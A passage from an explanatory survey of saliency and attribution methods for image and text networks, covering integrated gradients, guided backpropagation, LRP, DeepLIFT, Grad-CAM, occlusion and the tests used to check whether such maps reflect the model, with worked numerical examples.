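| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each score correctly measures how much the output changes between that baseline and the input. None of them is "the" importance of $x$.

With several features, the baseline can also change each feature's share of the total. For $S = x_1 x_2$ at $(3, 0.1)$, both features score 0.15 with the baseline $(0, 0)$, but $x_1$ scores 0.1 and $x_2$ scores 0.2 with the baseline $(1, 0)$. The output is 0 at both baselines, so completeness can't be used to choose between them.

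Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output close to zero, such as a black image for object recognition. They say that an output close to zero is not enough, because someone could make tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope to give it a score of zero for "elephant", and a map that used this photograph as the baseline might reflect those changes. For text, they set the numbers that represent the words to zero. No real sentence has this form, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

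A black image isn't a fully neutral baseline. A pixel that equals the baseline doesn't change between the baseline and the input, so it scores 0 however much the network relies on it. With a black baseline, the black ball on a white background again scores 0, while with a white baseline the ball can receive scores but the background can't. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) describes expected gradients, a method that averages the scores over many randomly drawn baselines. This makes the map depend less on any single image, but the user still has to choose where the baselines come from.

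The straight line from baseline to input is another choice. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. $x_1$ is smaller all along the line, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output change of 1 to $x_1$. The Shapley value, a rule from economics for sharing costs, instead switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. The output changes only when the second feature switches, so each feature scores 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

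They had hoped to settle such choices with axioms, which are properties that any good method should have. For example, a feature that never affects the output should score 0. They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that also treats interchangeable features equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from four other sets of axioms. Such a proof helps a user who wants exactly those properties, but other researchers have proved that no method can satisfy certain reasonable-sounding sets of properties.

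Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method relies on assumptions, which studies should report along with the map. For integrated gradients, this means reporting at least the baseline and the path, because without them a reader doesn't know what change the scores divide up.

### Changing the backward pass

Some methods work back from the logit to the pixels, as the gradient computation does, but use different rules. In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU unit passes a gradient on if the unit is on and blocks it if the unit is off. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which also blocks every negative gradient that arrives at a ReLU unit. If a gradient of −3 arrives at an active unit, the ordinary rule passes on −3 and the guided rule passes on 0. Only routes on which the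 gradient arriving at every ReLU unit is positive reach the image.

Guided backpropagation maps are sharp and often show fine details such as eyes and fur. But as Springenberg and colleagues note, the result is no longer a true gradient, so the scores do not measure how fast the logit changes. It is hard to say what they do measure. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) computed these maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both animals, and the two maps were almost identical. A map that hardly depends on the class cannot explain why the network chose one class over another. A stricter test is to randomise the network's weights and check whether the map changes.

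Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes back shares of the output instead of rates. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output as the total relevance and require every layer to preserve this total. In their basic rule, unit $k$ sends unit $i$ in the layer below it the share

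$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight between them. A unit then adds up the shares it receives. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contribute 4 and −1 to its sum of 3, they receive 8 and −2. At the pixels, positive relevance is meant to indicate evidence for the class and negative relevance evidence against it.

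Different maps can preserve the same total. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, including some that give implausible results. Their example is a rule that gives every pixel the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count against the prediction.

The scores can also depend on how the network carries out the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks of the form

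$$A = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad B = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

Networks $A$ and $B$ give the same output for every input. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the output is 1, but the basic LRP rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for $A$ and 2 and −1 for $B$. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The difference between the LRP maps is a fault if the goal is to learn how the output depends on the inputs, but someone studying the internal calculation might want different maps.

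Ancona and colleagues analyse a common variant of LRP in which the constants inside the network absorb some of the relevance. They prove that if all the nonlinear units are ReLUs, this variant is the same as gradient × input. The variant gives 3 and −1 for both $A$ and $B$. It gives 0 in the saturation example, although Sundararajan and colleagues describe LRP as a way to avoid the saturation problem.

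DeepLIFT, a related method, handles the saturation example. It also runs the network on a baseline and replaces the gradient at each unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, the input of the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the same as integrated gradients, but with only one backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT a good approximation to integrated gradients in most of their tests. It failed on a recurrent network that multiplies activations together, where its scores do not add up to the change in output.

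### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces one grid of activations, called a feature map or channel. In late layers, a channel may respond to something like a dog's face, and its grid shows roughly where the face is. Class activation mapping (CAM) uses these grids to locate the evidence for a class.

CAM requires a network that averages each final channel over the grid and computes the logits as weighted sums of these averages. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ in cell $(i, j)$ and $w^c_k$ is the channel's weight for class $c$, the map is

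$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The map's average over its cells equals the logit, apart from any constant. Many networks don't have the design CAM needs, and changing one means retraining it. Selvaraju and colleagues found that a standard network called VGG-16 gave the wrong top label for 30.4% of images, while a version adapted for CAM did so for 33.4%.

Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by using gradients as weights. It first averages the gradient of the logit over each channel's $Z$ cells, then forms the weighted sum and removes negative values:

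$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

Suppose a layer has two channels with four cells each:

| Cell | Channel 1: activation | Channel 1: gradient | Channel 2: activation | Channel 2: gradient | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
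| Bottom left | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

The average gradients are 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.3 for channel 2. The top right cell therefore gets $0.5 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.4$, which ReLU turns into 0. The finished map highlights the left side of the image, especially the top. Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU to keep only regions that support the class, and they found that without it the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. Because ReLU sets negative values to 0, a Grad-CAM map can't show evidence against the class.

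A Grad-CAM map has only as many values as the chosen layer's grid has cells. In the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, the grid is 14 by 14, so for an image of 224 by 224 pixels each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Software enlarges the map to fit the image, which makes it look smooth but adds no detail. An earlier layer may have a finer grid, but its channels tend to respond to simple patterns such as edges, which many classes share. Selvaraju and colleagues found that in a ResNet, another kind of network, maps from earlier layers were much worse at separating classes. Choosing a layer therefore means balancing detail against relevance to the class, and a map is hard to interpret without knowing which layer it came from.

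Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, shows details such as a cat's stripes within the region that Grad-CAM highlights. These details come from guided backpropagation, which produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog", so they are weaker evidence about the class than the region is.

### Occlusion

Covering part of the image and running the network again needs no gradients. The score of a patch $P$ is the drop in the output when something else replaces it:

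$$S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } P \text{ replaced}).$$

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network usually predicted the right breed, but it predicted "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in a late layer responded to text on the car, but covering a wheel reduced the probability of the correct class most. A channel's strong response to part of an image is therefore not enough to show that the network's output depends on that part.

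Occlusion measures the effect of an actual change to the image, so its results are unusually easy to interpret. But it is slow, because the network has to run again for each position of the square. The user also has to choose the square's size and what to fill it with. Ancona and colleagues show that the map changes with the size, and in their example only larger squares produced maps that highlighted the main subject. The grey square itself may also affect the network's output, since such squares were rare in the training images.

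Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a network outputs $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and both inputs are 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both score 0, even though removing both would reduce the output to 0. Ancona and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a handwritten zero. They removed pixels one at a time, in order of either their occlusion scores or their integrated gradients scores. The occlusion order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients order had the larger effect. They suggest that occlusion is better at finding the few most important pixels and integrated gradients at measuring the effect of many pixels together.

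### Recent versions and current use

Much recent work tries to make class activation maps more precise. Grad-CAM's averaging loses information about where in a channel the gradient is large. Suppose a channel's gradient is 0.8 in the first cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM gives all four cells a weight of 0.2. If the activation is 1 in the first cell and 5 in the second, the second cell gets the higher score, even though a small change there would not affect the logit. HiResCAM, an earlier alternative, multiplies activations and gradients cell by cell, so it gives the second cell a score of 0.

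In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) keep weights that vary across the grid but reduce them to the strongest patterns that the channels' gradients share. They also combine layers of different resolution when the object is small, reasoning that no weighting can show detail finer than one cell. They estimate that this stops being worthwhile once the object covers more than about four cells. On brain scans, where tumours fill only a few percent of the image, the highest point of their map fell on the tumour 71% more often than HiResCAM's did. The benefit of combining layers shrank from 21 percentage points for the smallest objects to 1 point for the largest.

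These figures measure how well a map finds a tumour that a person has outlined. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that a network may be using the surrounding tissue instead, in which case a faithful map would score badly.

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, work on the information lost when a ReLU unit is off. They rewrite a trained network as the difference between two networks without negative weights, using the identity

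$$\text{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b.$$

If the evidence for a feature is $a = 3$ and the evidence against it is $b = 5$, the original unit outputs 0. In the rewritten version, both parts have an activation of 5. These still cancel in the output, but they give the saliency method nonzero activations to use. SplitCAM applies a method related to Grad-CAM to the two parts. On VGG-16, the highest point of its best map fell on the object in 93.8% of images, compared with 88.7% for the best standard method.

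The results are less clear on measures that remove highlighted pixels and record the effect on the output. Different versions of SplitCAM did best on different measures, and the older LayerCAM was ahead on two of them. Random maps also did better than occlusion on all three measures of this kind, which suggests that the measures may be unreliable.

The older methods still seem to be the standard ones. Teaching slides from the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. Sarpong and Commey name integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT among the main methods, and Zimmermann and Loho compare their method with most of these. This evidence is indirect, since none of these sources includes a count of users, but it suggests that Grad-CAM is a common choice for convolutional networks and integrated gradients for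 other differentiable networks, including those that process text.

### Where, but not what or how

A saliency map can draw attention to a part of the input that people would not have thought to check. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms had identical scores, although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led the researchers to examine the network, and they found a design flaw that made all atoms of the same type contribute equally if they had the same numbers and types of bonds.

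A score for each feature can't show how features combine. Suppose two inputs are both 1, and compare three functions using integrated gradients with a baseline of zero:

| Function | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Output if one input becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both are necessary: $x_1 x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each adds half: $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

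The maps are identical, but removing $x_1$ affects each function differently. Occlusion gives different scores for the three functions, but its scores for the first are both 0, as they would be for a function that ignores both inputs. More generally, Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the methods they studied, the scores of every group of features add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model behaves linearly. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) adds that gradient-based methods generally fail to capture conflicts, in which features push the output in opposite directions.

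A saliency map also does not show what the network detected at the highlighted place. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores inside them. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. That is plausible, but the same scores could result from a response to colour, contrast or texture near the edge. Similarly, when a map highlights the stripes on a cat, the viewer infers that the network detected stripes. Testing that interpretation would require changing the pattern while keeping the colours and outline the same.

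Finally, a saliency map covers only one input. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, integrated gradients highlighted the word "charles" in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?" as evidence for a yes-or-no answer. Sundararajan and colleagues reasonably call this an undesirable correlation. We can't tell from the map whether the network treats other questions containing "charles" the same way without running it on more of them.

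## Tests of whether a saliency map reflects the model

A saliency map estimates which pixels a network relies on. Researchers have no correct answer to compare it with, so they test predictions that should hold if the map is faithful. Destroying what the network has learned should change the map, and removing the pixels with the highest scores should change the network's output.

### Randomising the network

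Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of the first kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the layer that produces the logits down towards the pixels, and compares the map with the original after each stage. Their main test case was Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and they randomised its weights in 17 stages.

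The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images this network does no better than guessing, so it has learned nothing about what distinguishes the classes. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps can't explain how images relate to labels.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps by computing the rank correlation between their pixel scores, both with and without the scores' signs. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

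The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map changed, but it still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

Whether integrated gradients and gradient × input pass depends on the measure. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the maps still scored as similar on the other measures, and a person could still make out the photographed bird in them. Both methods multiply by the input, and Adebayo and colleagues showed that even multiplying an image by random numbers gives a picture that resembles the image. Although Grad-CAM passes overall, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals by SSIM as those of guided backpropagation.

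Some of the maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. This can happen in a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, because the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding ReLU units are on. Which units are on stays the same across a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

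### Why guided backpropagation looks so sharp

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why guided backpropagation produces a recognisable picture even from a random network. They started with a network that has one layer of random filters, followed by a randomly weighted sum for each class.

A filter activates on a patch of the image if its weights, multiplied by the patch's pixels, add up to a positive number. The active filters point in many directions, but each has a positive component in the direction of the patch. Guided backpropagation blocks negative gradients, so it adds these filters with positive coefficients only. Their other components cancel out, leaving a pattern that resembles the patch. Together, these patterns approximately restore the whole image, whichever class the user asked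 about. The ordinary gradient adds the same filters with randomly positive and negative coefficients, so the components in the direction of the patch also cancel and only noise remains.

The result holds only when a network has many filters relative to the size of each filter, as convolutional networks usually do. About a thousand filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. A network whose hidden units each connect to every pixel needs far more units, and one with 70,000 still gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

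In a trained network, guided backpropagation only partly restores the input image. Trained filters respond to features such as edges, so flat patches drop out and the map looks clean, as if the network had picked out the animal. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by changing a photograph of a panda just enough for the network to label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. Randomising only the layers above the convolutional ones also left the guided map almost the same. The guided map therefore shows what the network's convolutional filters let through, but very little about how the network chooses a class.

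*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more favourably, as a picture of the input information the network uses rather than a score for each pixel. It mentions that people have used them to detect spurious correlations. Even under this interpretation, a brighter pixel is not necessarily more important.

### Rules that lose the class on the way down

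Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that most methods with modified backward passes ignore the later layers, as guided backpropagation does. These include the most commonly used versions of LRP, which separate positive from negative contributions and give the positive ones more weight.

The simplest of these versions passes on positive contributions only. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z_l$ with no negative entries, so the whole map is

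$$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n v,$$

where $v$ selects the class. Suppose every layer has two units. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and the second sends 40% and 60%. One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, another with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Relevance for class 1 | Relevance for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
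| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |

Each layer removes 70% of the remaining difference, and after a few more layers the two maps are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices behave this way under fairly mild conditions. In the limit, the last layer, which distinguishes the classes, can only make the whole map stronger or weaker.

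Real networks came close to this limit. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. In a test on 200 images, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from two random vectors instead of a class. For nearly all the modified methods, the two results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means exactly the same direction. DeepLIFT did not have the problem because it lets positive and negative relevance mix. When the researchers removed the mixing, it failed too. The basic LRP rule also avoids the problem because it amounts to gradient × input in ReLU networks.

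A common fix uses the basic rule in the top layers and the positive-weighted rule below. On VGG-16, this made the maps change with the class, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole areas while the details inside them stayed the same. Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the original sanity-check code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug corrected, the maps still don't depend on the last layer, so the method still fails, but the claim that nothing affects them was too strong.

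### What the sanity checks can't show

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can decide a test's result. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may respond to it too, so a good saliency method could produce the same map for both.

They therefore built tasks in which the right map should look different. In one, each picture contains two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. The guided backpropagation maps of a network trained on this task highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient did equally well. The evidence is example maps judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues warned against. It also doesn't contradict the findings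 about later layers, because training on the new task also changes the convolutional filters, which do affect guided backpropagation maps.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the similarity measure. SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that draws its scores at random would therefore get an excellent result. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may explain part of their success.

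Randomising the top of a network also leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them cannot make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. A theorem of Binder and colleagues covers two equally large groups of units, one with activations at least ten times those of the other. If random weights give the strong group a positive total, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. In a ResNet, which has connections that skip layers, randomising one layer left the logits strongly correlated with the original ones.

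Binder and colleagues conclude that the check should be used only to find out whether the map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, because a pass shows that something in the map depends on the weights, which is also true of a very noisy map. A failure is more informative if the network's output has changed a lot and the map has not. The nearly identical LRP maps for the cat and the dog are the clearest example.

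### Deletion and insertion curves

The other approach changes the image instead of the network. *RISE* (2018) defines two curves. The deletion curve tracks the probability of the class as pixels are removed, starting with those the map scores highest. A fast drop gives a small area under the curve, which is better. The insertion curve tracks the same probability as pixels are added to an empty image in the same order, so a large area is better.

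Suppose an image has four pixels, of which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are white (1) and $x_3$ and $x_4$ are black (0). The network's probability for the class is

$$0.4x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.3(1 - x_3) + 0.1(1 - x_4),$$

which equals 1 for this image. Map A ranks the pixels by their true weights, in the order $x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$. Map B gets two of them the wrong way round, with the order $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$. The table shows the probability after each deletion, first with black as the replacement and then with mid-grey (0.5).

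| Pixels deleted | Map A, black | Map B, black | Map A, grey | Map B, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Area under the curve | 0.575 | 0.525 | 0.688 | 0.700 |

The correct map scores better when deleted pixels are painted grey, but the wrong map scores better when they are painted black, because Map A's second step then paints a pixel that is already black, which deletes nothing. Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients involves the same difficulty, but here it affects the test that is supposed to judge the map.

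According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion curve also gives better scores to maps that pick out small regions sharply, while the insertion curve gives better scores to maps that are more spread out. The paper describes deletion as preferable because the first steps of deletion stay close to the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary black image.

Deleting pixels soon produces images unlike any in the network's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information evidently remained, and the first network failed largely because the images were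 so unlike its training data. A steep deletion curve can therefore mean that the map found the important pixels, or only that removing pixels in that order quickly made the images too unfamiliar for the network to classify.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues made retraining part of the test, which they called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each saliency method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained five new networks from scratch. A better method should reduce the new networks' accuracy more.

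The idea was first tested on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. The test deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

The results on ImageNet were embarrassing for the standard methods:

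| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after removing the top 90% |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

Removing pixels at random lowered accuracy more than removing those ranked highest by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. The last two rows of the table show variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than the methods it smooths.

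ROAR tests new networks, which can learn to use whatever is left after pixels are removed, so its results don't show that the gradient is worse than guessing at finding what the original network uses. If the original network relied on one pixel and its neighbour had the same colour, a retrained network would use the neighbour, and the first pixel would look unimportant under ROAR. Many such neighbours remain when a method's high scores are scattered, whereas removing the pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored highest tended to remove whole objects.

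This suggests that ROAR rewards smooth maps, and some direct evidence supports this. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, and found that Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method. When the researchers blurred their own maps, the difference disappeared. Blurring adds no information about the network, so the improvement must have come from the test. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias related to blurriness.

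Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues needed 540 modified datasets to test 18 versions of the methods. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD ("remove and debias"), which avoids retraining by making the removal less conspicuous. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, then tests the original network. With this filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking of the eight methods compared. The rankings with and without retraining had a rank correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the blurriness bias in ROAD as well.

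### A test of the tests on breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much such choices matter for one medical network, a vision transformer that classified MRI scans of single breasts as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A vision transformer cuts images into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. The paper compared seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and several based on attention weights, on 116 test scans.

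They deleted patches in four ways. The first two replaced each patch with black or white, using values outside the range of any test scan. The third used the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, removed the patch from the transformer's attention calculation, so it needed no replacement value. The table shows the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for methods that explain a specific class, averaged over the three classes.

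| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The best methods beat a random order by 0.176 with attention masking, but with black replacement every method was within about 0.01 of random, and HiResCAM was nominally worse. Someone who ran only the black-replacement test would conclude that none of the maps was much use.

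Poolpol and colleagues write that the rankings depend strongly on how patches are deleted, which is a little too strong for the replacement strategies alone. The same two methods led in all four columns, and their confidence intervals overlapped each time, so the changes in first place may be due to chance. The biggest change was in whether the test could distinguish good maps from random ones.

Other choices changed the ranking further. HiResCAM ranked below Grad-SAM on the full deletion curve, but above it on the first 30% of deletions and on insertion. GMAR's rank is uncertain because the paper reports 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another for what appears to be the same test.

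The largest change came from ignoring the class. Some attention methods produce one map for all classes, so the researchers averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, to make the comparison fair. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and it dropped from joint first to last among the real methods. Part of its advantage had evidently come from using maps specific to the class being explained.

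The network was right on only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that a map should be faithful to a weak network too, though they accept that the ranking may differ for a stronger one. They consider attention masking the most principled way to delete a patch, but it works only for transformers, and researchers developed most of these methods on convolutional networks.

### Comparing maps with boxes drawn by people

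Many papers also test whether a map highlights the object a person has outlined. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the outline. Other measures calculate how much of the map's total score lies inside the outline, or how much the highlighted region overlaps the outlined area.

But the network may be using something outside the outline. A faithful map of the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow would miss the animal's box, while an edge detector might well hit it without using the classifier at all. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues treat localisation and deletion tests as complementary because a map can do well on one and badly on the other. High localisation scores are also easier to get than they seem. In Zimmermann and Loho's comparison, random maps hit the object 45.8% of the time, presumably because the objects filled much of the picture.

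Guided backpropagation was the best of the standard methods in that comparison. It also beat integrated gradients at finding pixels whose removal affects the output. In earlier deletion tests by Binder and colleagues, guided backpropagation and LRP clearly outperformed the gradient. A map that shows the same object for every class can still do well on such tests, because most ImageNet photographs have one main object, which usually covers the pixels that matter for the right class. A photograph with a cat and a dog would reveal that the map doesn't distinguish between classes, but datasets with one object per image contain few such photographs.

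A saliency map's overlap with an outline therefore measures its agreement with the person who drew the outline. The overlap is evidence of faithfulness only when we have independent reason to believe that the network uses the outlined object. Yona and Greenfeld provided such a reason in the task with the espresso and the baboon, which they designed so that a network could be accurate only by using the right half of the picture.

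## Why one prediction can have many saliency maps

The randomisation tests check whether a saliency map depends on a network's weights. A map can pass them and still depend on things that have no effect on the network's output.

### Adding the same function to every logit

The softmax function uses only the differences between logits. If someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, the probability of class $c$ becomes

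$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g} e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}},$$

so no probability changes for any input. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that $g$ can be any function at all, so a gradient map of a logit can be given almost any appearance without affecting a single prediction.

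Suppose a network with two inputs has the logits $2x_1$ and 0. The gradient of the first logit is $(2, 0)$, so only $x_1$ appears to matter. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits changes this gradient to $(2, 5)$. A saliency map of this gradient now ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$, although changing $x_2$ affects neither probability.

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not keep such a $g$ out of the logits. This makes it puzzling that gradient maps of ordinary networks look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class, and that the gradient reflects this. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with penalties that strengthened or weakened this link. Strengthening the link gave maps that were better at finding pixels whose removal did little harm, even when the pixels were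 removed from the input of a separate, ordinary network. It also reduced accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. They only conjecture that ordinary training has a similar effect. If it does, a map may look sensible because it reflects what members of a class look like, and may reveal little about how the network tells classes apart.

One remedy is to explain the difference between two logits, since $g$ cancels. In the example, the difference is $2x_1$ for both versions of the network. This also explains specifically why the network prefers one class to another.

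The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so explaining the loss also removes $g$. But the gradient of the loss can still change a lot when the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a tiny, rapid wave, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its gradient can change by 10.

### Recoding the input

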